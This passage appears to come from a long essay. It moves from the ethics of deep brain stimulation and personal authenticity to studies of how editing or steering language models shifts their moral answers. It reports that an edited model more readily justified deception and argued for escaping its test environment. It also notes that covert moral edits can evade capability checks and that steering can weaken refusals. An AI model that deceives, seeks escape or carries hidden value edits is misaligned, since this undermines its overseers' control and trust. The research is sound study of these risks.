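The first answer fits the Dutch patient up to a point, since he helped to decide on the strange turn his life took and could explain it. The second raises doubts about his options. If the nursing home had offered him a better life, or if he hadn't learned to see dependence as shameful, he might have chosen to keep a clear mind. The third doesn't fit him at all. A man who loses his job can still think about what has happened to him and decide what to do next, but stimulation took that ability away from the patient. Baylis, who thinks most worries about DBS and identity are mistaken, makes an exception for cases like his. She accepts that DBS can be a real threat when it undermines agency, by which she means the ability to make informed and rational choices.

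It is also easy to find a story that explains a change. Someone who has stopped caring about an old friend can say that they grew apart, and everyone, including him, may accept this. The men who defended their choice of a photograph they had actually rejected had no trouble finding reasons. Schechtman's second constraint excludes stories that contradict the facts, but people often don't know the relevant facts about their own motives. Other people's acceptance is a further check. A patient's wife may notice when his explanation doesn't fit his behavior, but she may also reject a true story because she dislikes it. Baylis acknowledges that others can be mistaken or hostile, and she wants balance rather than obedience to their opinion. It still seems odd that a patient's identity could depend on whether his family is willing to listen to him.

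### Values that fit together

Pugh and colleagues combine the view that people discover their true selves with the view that they create them. They say that a person values something if he believes it is good, meaning that he thinks he has reasons to pursue it. Valuing in this sense is narrower than having a stable disposition, since a father may protect his children all his life without having any opinion about his reasons. On their account, the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together. When two desires conflict, the person considers which is more worth satisfying, given everything else he values and believes, and the desire he prefers can become part of his true self.

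The idea comes from the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom, who gives three reasons why the parts of a person's mind that fit together are good candidates for the true self. These parts last because the person has reasons for them. The person can also defend them if challenged, and feels comfortable owning them.

A true self of this kind can change a great deal, but not all at once. Pugh and colleagues compare it to a raft that sailors must rebuild at sea, replacing some planks while standing on others. A change is authentic if the person can make sense of it through something they valued all along. On this reading, the spirits changed Scrooge without reprogramming him. They showed him that he would die alone and despised, which worked because he already minded dying that way. The account also offers an answer to Erler and Hope. Someone who isn't sure about a desire can ask whether it fits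 a set of values with a history, and whether she came to it through changes that made sense to her at the time.

To apply this to the Dutch patient, we would need to know what he cared about before he was ill. If he had always been an active man who hated to rely on others, his choice fits those values. But if he used to say that losing his mind was the worst thing he could imagine, his choice is puzzling and might have come from despair at being bedridden. Horstkötter and de Wert's account of the case doesn't include this history.

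Pugh and colleagues also distinguish inauthentic traits from inauthentic values, which they think are worse. The 70-year-old man with unwanted urges could still weigh them against his improved movement and decide whether the treatment was worth it. But suppose stimulation makes a patient apathetic, and he says he wants to keep the settings because he doesn't care what else they do. The treatment has then affected the values he would use to judge it. Pugh and colleagues would give his preference much less weight, especially if he says something different with the stimulator off.

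The distinction is harder to apply in psychiatry, where doctors may be trying to change what a patient wants. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, point out that stimulation might weaken a woman's desire to be thin, help her resist that desire, or make her less afraid of eating. If it only helps her resist, she can act on values she already had, but if it changes the desire, her values may change too. In the 2017 article, Pugh and colleagues argue that even this change can be authentic if she agreed to the treatment because she wanted to stop wanting to be thin. She can then understand the change through her earlier wish, although she doesn't understand how the current caused it.

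Pugh and colleagues also accept the uncomfortable consequence that staying thin may be an authentic value for a woman who has had anorexia for many years, if she has built a coherent character around it. A harder case is a patient with two coherent sets of values, one that belongs to the illness and one that doesn't. She has no neutral way to choose between them, since any value she appeals to comes from one set or the other. Pugh and colleagues admit that they have no easy answer, but reply, fairly, that someone who believes in a hidden true self would still have to work out which set was the true one.

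A slow edit could cause a different problem. Suppose stimulation makes time with friends a little less enjoyable. The man reasonably sees them less and takes up solitary hobbies, and after a few years he concludes that friendship was never very important to him. Each small change made sense to him, so he might pass the test even though the stimulation started the process. To catch this, someone would have to compare him with what he was like years ago and find out why he stopped enjoying his friends' company.

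### The belief that the true self is good

Pugh and colleagues were answering Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill, who had argued in 2016 that the true self has little to do with history. Someone may have had OCD for so long that more obsessions would fit her life story, yet her true self might be better off without them. On this view, authenticity concerns a person as she is now, and what belongs to her true self depends on values. Pugh and colleagues object that if we look only at the present, we can check her present values only against themselves.

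Nyholm and O'Neill suggest that if a patient's values are unstable, we can look at which values other people generally regard as legitimate, even if they don't share them. If his values in one state of mind fall within that range and his values in another fall well outside it, the first set is more likely to express his true self. By this test, the Dutch patient was clearly closer to his true self when lucid, because ruinous spending and megalomania are outside the range. His decision to choose mania over immobility is probably within it, because reasonable people disagree about whether they would rather lose their mobility or their judgement.

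Psychologists including Nina Strohminger, Joshua Knobe and George Newman have studied how people think about the true self. According to a review by Newman and colleagues, which Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu cite, people tend to associate the true self, whether their own or someone else's, with good features, especially morally good ones. They also tend to think of these features as deep, biological and unchanging. This would explain why a man who becomes kinder seems to be revealing who he really is, while a man who becomes cruel seems not to be himself.

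But people disagree about what is good. Suppose a patient became very religious after surgery. Even if his devout sister and his atheist wife agreed about everything he said and did, his sister might say that he had finally become his true self, while his wife might attribute the change to the electrodes. Pugh notes that whoever assesses the true self tends to see it as good and moral, so an argument about whether a change is authentic may really be an argument about whether it is an improvement. This tendency doesn't explain every judgment, because some patients dislike a change and still say that it reflects who they are, as Janet did when she lost interest in other people.

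These findings show how people judge someone's true self, but not that the judgements are correct. Somebody's true self might be unpleasant. Pugh and colleagues think it is especially strange to decide what is authentic to one person by consulting the values of others. They quote John Stuart Mill, who thought that a person's own way of living is best for him "because it is his own mode". They fear that doctors who judged authenticity by the range of accepted values would in practice do what they themselves thought best for the patient and call it respect for his autonomy.

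Nyholm and O'Neill replied in a 2017 article, *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value: Further Reflections*. They agree that we partly discover and partly create the true self. They also propose a more local standard. If a patient and his family find it easier to share values when he is in one state of mind, that state may be closer to his true self, provided that sharing values helps the relationship work well. They add that families should let patients decide what the shared values mean to them, because patients can feel alienated when others impose values on them.

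This is an improvement, since a family usually knows a patient better than the general public. But illness can make people easy to live with. Janet's friends might well have found it easier to share values with her when she was ill, before she began to speak her mind. The condition that the relationship must work well is meant to deal with this, but a timid wife and a satisfied husband may both say that their marriage works well.

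### Feeling authentic and being able to decide

On the views discussed so far, a person can be wrong about whether they are authentic. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer is more interested in whether patients feel authentic. In *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011), she argued that writers on DBS had neglected patients' experiences of authenticity and alienation. In *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), she discusses a case in which stimulation made a patient less competent to make decisions but also made him feel less alienated. If he can't both be competent and feel authentic, then respecting his autonomy and respecting his authenticity would require different things.

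The Dutch patient may have faced this conflict. If he felt most like himself when he was on his feet, his doctors could give him that feeling only by taking away his competence. We don't know how he felt, though, and his own account would be hard to interpret. Mania often makes people feel confident and fully alive, so a manic patient might sincerely say he had never felt more himself. That feeling could be good for him, but it would be weak evidence that he was living by his own values.

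*Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), a reply to Kraemer, rejects her contrast, arguing that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity. The Dutch patient still faces his dilemma, because he can't have everything he needs, but the argument affects what doctors should check. They test competence by checking whether a patient can understand and remember the relevant information and use it to decide. A patient whose values had drifted could pass, because he could explain the risks accurately and still weigh them by values he had acquired from the stimulation.

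### What an investigator should measure

Pugh's main complaint about this literature is that writers treat personality, identity, authenticity and autonomy as one thing, when each can change separately. The Dutch patient's behaviour changed dramatically, but he remained numerically the same person. His ability to decide disappeared when the current was on and returned when it was off, and whether he was authentic in either state depends on the account of authenticity. The 70-year-old man lost some autonomy over his actions but kept his values and could still decide about his treatment. A patient whose values had drifted might behave much as before, with no sign that anything was wrong.

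Pugh distinguishes local autonomy, which concerns one decision, from global autonomy, which concerns a longer stretch of someone's life. The Dutch patient made a locally autonomous decision that took away much of his global autonomy.

Even "personality" is ambiguous. Some researchers define it so broadly that it includes sensation and movement, and de Haan and colleagues point out that, by such a definition, DBS for a movement disorder also affects personality. Two studies may therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether personality changed without disagreeing about any patient. Each account suggests something different for an investigator to look for.

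| Account | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A true self to discover | The patient's lasting dispositions before the illness, and which of his attitudes support most of the others |
| A self that people create | Whether he identifies with the change once he knows its cause, and whether he finds that cause alienating |
| A life story, shared with others | Whether he can explain the change in a way that fits the facts, and whether people close to him accept the explanation |
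| Values that fit together | What he values and why, before surgery and at intervals afterwards, with the stimulator on and off |
| Widely accepted or shared values | How far his values overlap with those of his family and of people generally, and whether the people judging him approve of the change |
| Feelings of authenticity | How alienated he feels, recorded separately from his competence to decide |

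Researchers have done little of this so far. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covered 77 works, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and only two reported quantitative data. Standard questionnaires may not be enough. Pugh describes a study of 27 patients with Parkinson's disease in which interviews revealed important changes that several personality scales had missed.

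Pugh recommends interviewing patients, carers and families at several points, beginning before treatment, and asking not only whether they like a change but also what beliefs and values lie behind their opinions of it. Patients in one study felt estranged from themselves in two ways: some felt they were losing who they were, and others felt they were getting back who they had been before the disease. He also wants researchers to stop assuming that any change is a failure to adjust, as he thinks some early studies did.

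It is less clear how much investigators should learn from patients as extreme as the Dutch man. Bluhm, Cabrera and McKenzie (2019), in *What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation*, argue that the debate about identity frames the problem too narrowly. According to Pugh, they think mania raises a different kind of concern from the ones patients typically face as they adjust to treatment. They are probably right about competence, which most patients never lose. But a patient's values could change gradually while the patient remains competent, and doctors would have less reason to look for that change.

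Some of the measurements would have been easy to make for the Dutch patient. His carers were already switching the stimulation off so that he could reconsider. Each time, they could have recorded his reasons as well as his decision, and asked what he remembered of the weeks on the ward. They could also have asked his relatives what he used to say, before he was ill, about growing dependent or losing his mind. If his reasons had stayed the same from one review to the next and matched what his relatives remembered, that would have been good evidence that he was still choosing by his own long-standing values.

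## Ten edited facts and a language model's moral answers

The Dutch patient's carers could question him only a few times, and he might have remembered his earlier answers. Researchers can copy a language model, edit the copy and ask both versions the same thousands of questions. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They rewrote ten facts in Llama 3 8B, an openly released model from Meta with about eight billion weights. None of the facts concerned morality, but the edited model wrote differently about moral questions, and an automated summary of the differences included a greater tendency to justify harm or deception.

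### How to rewrite one fact

The edits used rank-one model editing (ROME), a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The team first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On average, the model gave the right next word a probability of 27%. This fell to about 8% when they scrambled the numbers representing the subject's name. They then restored the original activations at one point in the network at a time, to see where this would raise the probability again. One of the most effective points was a middle layer, as the model processed the end of the subject's name, where restoring the activation recovered nearly half of the lost probability.

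Most of this effect came from a part of the layer that processes each word, or piece of a word, separately. Meng and colleagues treat its last step as a store of keys and values. In the earlier example, the key is the input k that stands for the Eiffel Tower. The layer's grid of weights, W, multiplies k to give the value Wk, the output that carries what the model has stored about the tower.

To move the tower to Rome, an engineer runs the model on some short texts that end with the tower's name and averages the keys. Next she searches for a value v that would make the model answer "Rome" without changing what kind of thing it takes the tower to be. Then she changes W so that k produces v. Many changes would do this, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least, measured by the sum of the squared errors in their outputs. If W′ is the new grid, the solution is

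W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

C is a grid that records how the layer's keys are spread out, which the team estimated from Wikipedia text, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Minimising the squared error while requiring W′k = v gives (W′ − W)C = λkᵀ for some column of numbers λ, so the change to the weight grid, W′ − W, is λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Substituting this into W′k = v gives λ. The change is a column multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

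### Why the change spreads

Like the simplest correction to W, ROME also shifts the output for other keys. For another key x, the shift is p(v − Wk), where

p = (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

If the keys are spread evenly in all directions, C cancels out and the share p is again the simple overlap (k·x)/(k·k).

A small example shows how large the share can be. Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0.8, 0.6). In a value, the first number is the strength of "Paris" and the second is the strength of "Rome", and both landmarks start with the value (1, 0). The edit changes the Eiffel Tower's value to (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). The two keys overlap by 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the Louvre receives 80% of the change and its value becomes (0.2, 0.8). The layer now associates the Louvre more strongly with Rome than with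 Paris, although the engineer meant to edit only the Eiffel Tower.

ROME is designed to avoid this by accounting for where the other keys lie, but it can't always succeed. If a third subject has the key (0, 1), which doesn't overlap with the Eiffel Tower's, a correction of this kind gives the Louvre a share of 0.8 + 0.6t and the third subject a share of t. The number t can be chosen freely, but no choice makes both shares zero.

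| Correction | Eiffel Tower | Louvre | Third subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple correction (t = 0) | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Correction that spares the Louvre (t = −1.33) | 100% | 0% | −133% |
| ROME, counting all three keys equally (t = −0.35) | 100% | 59% | −35% |

A negative share is a shift in the opposite direction. To leave the Louvre unchanged, the engineer would have to shift the third subject more than the Eiffel Tower is shifted. ROME's edit has the smallest total of squared shifts, but it moves both the Louvre and the third subject.

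This problem arises because there are three keys and only two dimensions. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Knowledge in Superposition* that real models have the same problem, because they represent far more things than they have dimensions. They calculated p for pairs of facts in six families of models, including Llama 3, and found overlap in every layer they examined. Most values of p were close to zero, but a few were large, and larger models tended to have less overlap. The effects of successive edits add up. They partly cancel if the changes point in different directions, but Hu and colleagues report that dozens or hundreds of ROME edits in a row can make a model unusable.

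After a single edit, the damage to neighbouring facts seems to be small on average. Later layers still process the changed output, so a shift in one layer may not change the answer. Meng and colleagues checked subjects close to the edited one, such as the Louvre when the edit was about the Eiffel Tower. Before a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one for 78% of these neighbours, and afterwards it did so for 75%. For the larger model GPT-J, the figure fell from 83% to 79%. Ordinary further training of one layer on the new fact was far less precise and reduced GPT-J's figure to 10%.

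The formula also predicts what will leak into other texts. Whatever the other key is about, the shift points along v − Wk, from the old answer towards the new one. An edit that moves someone to Albania should therefore shift other texts slightly towards Albania, but the formula gives no such reason to expect them to become crueller.

### Two hundred proposed differences

Pope and colleagues took their ten edits from a standard set of factual questions. One edit gave 1815 as the year of death of Thomas Farnaby, an English schoolmaster who died in 1647. Another had the theatre director Abel Seyler living in Tirana, Albania, when he died. Others concerned a Soviet missile, a class of British steam locomotives and the university that a television newsreader attended.

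The edits raised accuracy on the ten questions from 36% to 98%, and accuracy was just as high when the team reworded the questions. But accuracy on questions that required the model to draw a conclusion from the new facts rose only from 57% to 59%. The edits also changed some answers about similar subjects. The stability score for those answers averaged 0.80, where 1 would mean no change.

The team then collected written answers from the original and edited models to three sets of prompts. The persona set has 135 groups of statements about personality, beliefs and goals, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect", and the models had to say whether they would make such statements. The second set contains sentence openings from Wikipedia, mostly about people, professions and religions. The third contains questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what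 happens if you eat watermelon seeds.

For each group of prompts, GPT-5 read 20 answers from each model and proposed a difference between them in a short paragraph. A judge model made by Alibaba then read the proposed difference and one new answer at a time, without being told which model had written the answer, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the answer matched the original model. The new answers were to prompts GPT-5 hadn't seen, so a difference that appeared only by chance in the first answers would be unlikely to help the judge. The judge gave 200 such ratings for each proposed difference.

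The strength of a difference is the chance that the judge rates a random answer from the original model above a random answer from the edited one. Guessing would give 50%. Pope and colleagues accepted a difference if its strength exceeded 50% by more than chance could easily explain. With 200 differences to test, some would pass by luck, so they tightened the threshold until they could expect only about 5% of the accepted differences to be false.

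They first tried the method on a model they instructed to play one of 36 characters, such as a narcissist or a believer in Hinduism. In every run, at least one confirmed difference identified the character, even though the prompts in that group were about something else. So the method can find a real change, although an instruction to play a narcissist is probably a much stronger change than ten factual edits.

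They also used it on two other interventions, in which developers had trained one model on examples of reasoning and another to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of differences that passed in three runs.

| Intervention | Persona statements (135 proposed) | Sentence openings (50 proposed) | Misconception questions (15 proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten factual edits | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
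| Training on reasoning | 108.0 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

A yes-or-no test would have missed nearly all of the effects of the factual edits. This test uses the same persona statements and compares the probabilities that a model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer. After the ten edits, the probability of endorsing a trait changed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points across the 135 groups.

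The clearest differences in the written answers fit the formula well. When the edited model continued sentences about entertainers, it often turned them into exiles, prisoners or assassination victims with links to the Soviet Union or Albania. The judge could use this to order 88% of pairs correctly. The model also turned open questions into quizzes and psychological questionnaires, which Pope and colleagues tentatively attribute to the format of the questions used for the edits. Other differences concerned morality. According to the summary, the edited model more often endorsed maximising utility and gaining dominance, and was more willing to justify harm or deception.

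### Moral drift or general damage?

The blind test makes it very likely that the edits changed the model's answers on many persona questions, because a judge couldn't have kept recognising the edited model otherwise. It is much less clear that the model became more willing to harm or deceive. GPT-5 wrote the summary by grouping the confirmed differences into themes, and nobody tested the themes. Pope and colleagues suggest testing them in future work.

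In the full summary, the theme about harm and deception is based on eight differences, and the one about quizzes and questionnaires on 40. Four of the eight are also among the 40. A judge who recognised the edited model by its multiple-choice format could have confirmed those four even if the part about harm was wrong. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a proposed difference often combines several features, and that passing the test doesn't make every clause accurate.

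The individual moral differences are also weak. One concerned statements about being dishonest or harmful for the sake of good results. The original model's answers discussed when blunt honesty would help or hurt, while the edited model's more readily accepted deception and broken promises as a means to good ends. The judge put 58% of pairs in the right order. Another difference concerned an AI's desire to escape from a closed test environment. The edited model more often described the environment as a prison and argued for escape, and the judge again got 58% right. When the judge applied the same description to answers on other topics, it got 49%, no better than guessing. So this difference, if it was real, didn't extend far beyond the statements where GPT-5 found it.

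The yes-or-no results deserve more weight than Pope and colleagues give them. A one-word answer can't show that a model has started to write like a psychologist, but it should give some sign if the model's values have shifted toward deception. In the group about being dishonest for good ends, the edited model's probability of endorsing the trait fell by 1.7 percentage points, and it also fell slightly for escaping the test environment. These shifts are too small to show that the model had improved, but they don't suggest that it had become worse. However, what a model writes at length is closer to conduct than a one-word answer is.

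General damage could explain much of this. The summary also reports that the edited model repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost track of the topic far more often. A model that loses track of a question about honesty may produce a callous sentence for much the same reason that it produces a sentence about Belarus. In the example of the woman who stopped visiting her friend, this would correspond to losing the ability to visit rather than ceasing to care about the friend.

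The software may have made such damage worse. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that the original ROME program departed from the published formula by using the key inconsistently. As a result, some single edits disabled GPT-J, and long sequences of edits eventually made it collapse. A corrected program made changes orders of magnitude smaller. Pope and colleagues don't say which version they used. If it was the original, some of the side effects could come from an easily fixed programming error.

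A sham edit, which is the same kind and size as a real one but should change nothing, would help to separate these explanations. For instance, the team could have made ten equally large edits about invented names that never appear in the prompts. If the edited model had still seemed to justify deception more readily, the content of the ten facts would not have mattered. Pope and colleagues report no such control. They also tested only one set of ten edits on one starting model, so another ten facts might have had quite different effects.

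If the starting model had few stable dispositions, there was little for the edits to change. Pope and colleagues call it a base model, and its answers read like those of a model not trained for conversation. They included first-person anecdotes and quotations from scripture, and sometimes got stuck repeating names. Such a model produces likely continuations of a text, so one answer may endorse honesty and the next may reject it.

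The number 41 also depends heavily on the judge, and it varied considerably between runs with the same judge. When Pope and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models as the judge instead, only nine of the 135 persona differences passed at the usual settings. The other differences could still be real, because a less sensitive judge will miss some real ones.

### Training on reasoning and forgetting Harry Potter

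The model trained on reasoning changed much more, and the evidence that its moral answers changed is stronger. Its developers had further trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger Chinese model. Pope and colleagues confirmed 108 of the 135 persona differences on average. The new model usually rejected harm, emphasised honesty and supported human supervision, whereas the original sometimes endorsed deception or the pursuit of power. In this case, the yes-or-no test results also showed a change. The probability of endorsing statements fell by 32 percentage points for those against LGBTQ rights and by 22 points for those against immigration.

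This effect was unplanned, though most people would welcome it. Pope and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 had learned such attitudes from human feedback and passed them on through its worked solutions. But the original model was so erratic that the new one may have acquired consistent attitudes rather than exchanged one set for another. Many of the confirmed differences were also partly about style. For statements about narcissism, the judge put 90% of pairs in the right order, but the probability of endorsing the statements had hardly changed. The new model was easy to recognise because it analysed the statements step by step.

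In the third intervention, researchers had trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The judge confirmed none of the 135 persona differences, even though this test was more sensitive than the one for the factual edits, with 400 ratings per difference instead of 200. So the method doesn't find differences in every modified model, which makes the 41 differences confirmed for the factual edits more credible. This result isn't a substitute for a sham edit, though, because the model, the way it was modified and the purpose were all different.

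Making the model forget Harry Potter also made it worse at completing sentences about real people and institutions. It left blanks, gave vague answers or got people's roles wrong. None of the confirmed differences mentioned Harry Potter, and even with the strongest one, the judge put only 64% of pairs in the right order. This looks like mild damage to knowledge, with no sign of a change in values.

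The one discrepancy concerned utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. After the training, the model was about nine percentage points less likely to endorse statements in favour of it. This is several times the average shift after the factual edits, but the judge couldn't reliably tell the two models' written answers on the subject apart. With the factual edits, the written answers differed but the yes-or-no answers barely changed. Researchers who use only one of these tests can therefore miss differences that the other would find.

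### Editing moral judgements on purpose

Factual edits might change moral answers by accident, but in *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) edited moral judgements directly, treating them as if they were facts. For example, they changed the usual ending of "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates" from "accountability" to "self-incrimination". They built more than 1,200 such edits around four ethical theories and tested them mainly on GPT-2 XL.

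With ROME, the model almost always gave the new judgement in response to the exact sentence. It still did so 79% of the time when Ripa and Davies changed the verb, for instance from "demonstrates" to "showcases", but only 27% of the time when they reworded the action. An edit that makes "cheating" a sign of creativity may thus leave "committing academic dishonesty" as bad as before. Such an edit changes what the model writes after certain words, whereas a value, in the sense of a stable disposition, should survive a change of wording.

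When a small set of added weights was trained on the new judgement, that judgement carried over to reworded actions 86% of the time. Ripa and Davies suggest that moral judgement may be spread more widely through a network than facts are. That may be right, but ROME was at an obvious disadvantage here because it takes its key from the wording of the action.

They also checked whether the edits affected judgements about other actions, and found almost no change in the probability of the relevant word. They rightly describe this test as limited, because if the word's probability was already low before the edit, it could hardly fall much further.

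Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found much broader effects. They edited how a model would act in a given situation, or how it would judge a given action. In one situation, a student discussing a group project with the other members can either credit them for their work, which is the good action, or exaggerate his own contribution, which is the bad one. A single edit also shifted the model's accuracy on other moral scenarios, drawn from a collection of 1,001, and edits could raise or lower it. ROME and further training had larger effects than describing the desired behaviour in the prompt. Answers about justice and virtue changed most, while answers about duties changed less.

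These results don't necessarily contradict those of Ripa and Davies, who used an older model and tested whether a particular word would reappear. But it is unclear what had spread. The scenarios in each set have a similar format, so their keys probably overlap, and an edit that makes the model answer "wrong" in one case may make it favour "wrong" in all of them. The collection contains equal numbers of good and bad actions, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. A fall to around that level could mean that the model was giving the same answer regardless of the action, whereas a fall well below it would mean that the model still distinguished good actions from bad ones but chose the bad.

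Huang and colleagues also tested whether the moral edits damaged other abilities. The table shows Llama 3 8B's percentage accuracy before and after editing with ROME, averaged over five edits in each direction.

| Test | Before | After edits towards harm | After edits towards kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false general knowledge | 62.2 | 61.8 | 61.0 |
| Open questions on general knowledge | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.1 |
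| School mathematics | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.5 |

The mathematics score is surprisingly high for a model of this size, so that test may have been too easy to reveal much damage. The other three scores had plenty of room to fall, but none dropped by more than about one percentage point. Huang and colleagues point out that such small drops would help someone corrupt a model without being noticed. An engineer who tested only its knowledge and reasoning would find almost nothing wrong.

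## Steering one behaviour of a language model and measuring the rest

Pope and colleagues reported no sham edit to compare with their ten factual edits. Activation steering makes such controls easier, because an engineer can vary its strength, reverse it, or add a random direction instead. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three language models towards one behaviour at a time, such as thoroughness or empathy, and measured the effect on 66 others. They detected side effects in a third to a half of the cases tested. Most of these effects had more to do with how much the model elaborated than with anything like its values. However, other researchers have found that steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, which is closer to a value.

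### How a steering direction is made

For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair are versions of the same request, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. A program runs the model on both and records the activations in a middle layer at the end of each prompt. It subtracts one from the other and averages the differences over all the pairs. If the average difference is δ, with length |δ|, the steering direction is

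v = δ / |δ|.

Averaging the differences removes much of what is specific to one pair. If two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), which keeps only the part they share. But averaging also keeps any unintended difference that the pairs share. If the prompts for thoroughness were always more formal, the direction would include some formality, so steering for thoroughness would also make the model more formal.

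To steer, the program changes each activation h at the chosen layer to

h′ = h + αnv,

where n is the average length of the activations at that layer and α is the strength. With α = 0.02, the added vector is a fiftieth as long as a typical activation. The program makes this change at every word of the prompt and the reply.

Steering does not change the model's weights, so the network does not adapt to it over months, whereas the Australian patient's brain may have adapted to stimulation. But text the model wrote while steered stays in the conversation and can still influence its later replies.

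### Sixty-seven behaviours measured against each other

The models were Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, where the last number gives the size in billions of weights. Not every direction works, so Ong and colleagues counted only those that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They still measured side effects on all 67 behaviours.

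Some behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests, appear only with certain prompts, so the team used 96 prompts of six kinds: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset customers and others needing support, creative writing, and requests that were or seemed potentially harmful. For each direction, they looked for the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent, so general damage is a less likely explanation for any changes in behaviour than it was for the factual edits. They then collected four replies to each prompt at each of five strengths. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

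For each prompt, the team fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. If s is a reply's score, α the strength used for it and ᾱ the average strength, the slope of the line is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²,

where Σ means adding up over the 20 replies. The slope is the change in score per unit of strength. Averaging it over the 96 prompts gives one entry in a large table, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Multiplying the entry by the width of the range of strengths turns it into points on the scale.

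For example, suppose the strengths are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the average scores for empathy are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.4. The slope is 0.011/0.001 = 11. The strengths span 0.04, so steering from one end to the other raises empathy by 11 × 0.04 = 0.44 points.

Ong and colleagues counted an effect as detected if it was large compared with the variation between prompts, using a threshold meant to keep false detections to about 5%.

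| Model | Share of possible side effects detected | Median size of those detected | Strongest tenth of those detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33% | 0.20 points | 0.44 points or more |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 0.25 points | 0.78 points or more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 0.25 points | 0.76 points or more |

A typical direction changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours. The medians somewhat overstate the typical side effect, because the study could rarely detect side effects smaller than about 0.1 points. Side-effect sizes also aren't comparable between models, because each model tolerated different steering strengths.

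A few effects were very large. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (making suggestions nobody asked for) by 1.09 points on a scale that spans three points. Steering towards minimal answers reduced the use of examples by 0.92 points. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

As a control, the team steered in a random direction at 7.5 times the usual strength. Scores moved by about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the median effect. This suggests that the side effects came from what the directions contained, though the control had only six test cases.

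The ratings are also a weak point. A second judge model from a different company ranked replies almost identically, but both models could make the same mistakes. One team member rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. Agreement with the judge met the team's standard for only four of the 15 behaviours. Two of those four, empathy and the detection of harmful intent, are among the behaviours closest to values.

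### Elaboration, style and values

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's table. Each steered behaviour has a number a for how much it makes the model elaborate, and each measured behaviour has a number b for how much it rises when the model elaborates. The product a × b predicts the table entry for each pair. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching have a high b, while punchy copy and minimal answers have a negative b. Hundreds of side effects can therefore come largely from one change in how much the model says.

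Ong and colleagues have good evidence that the pattern isn't just the result of the judge giving longer replies higher marks. When they adjusted the scores for length, the pattern accounted for more of the variance, between 71% and 76%. In unsteered replies, the largest pattern accounted for at most 10%. So steering seems to change what the replies contain, although the directions with the highest a also lengthened replies most.

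Elaborating isn't a value, and neither are most of the 67 behaviours. They can be sorted roughly as follows.

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Style | Humour, analogies, punchy advertising copy, narrative detail, simple language for beginners |
| Working habits | Writing tests for code, making small changes to a program, checking an answer, asking for clarification |
| Close to values about harm | Refusing risky requests, detecting harmful intent, withholding dangerous detail, asking before doing something irreversible, avoiding unnecessary personal data |
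| Close to values about honesty | Disclosing uncertainty, keeping claims within the evidence, correcting a user's false premise |
| Close to values about care | Empathy, calming an upset user, taking responsibility for a customer's problem |

Even the last three groups describe conduct. The judge scored empathy by whether a reply acknowledged the user's feelings, which a model could do as a matter of style. It scored strictness about refusal partly by how heavily the model hedged its answer. A terser model would write fewer warnings and seem less strict, even if it gave the possible harm as much weight as before. This could matter most for Qwen, where the elaboration pattern accounts for about 60% of the effects on four core safety behaviours, measured by squared size, compared with just over 40% for the Gemma models.

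A change in values should also hold across different situations, but the data can't show whether these effects do. On Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues reliably measured the average effect over six kinds of prompt, but the differences between kinds were poorly reproducible.

But between 43% and 50% of the detected effects came mostly from something other than elaboration, the main pattern. An engineer who corrected for length and then assumed that the other behaviours were unchanged would miss many of these effects.

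### Why comparing directions doesn't work

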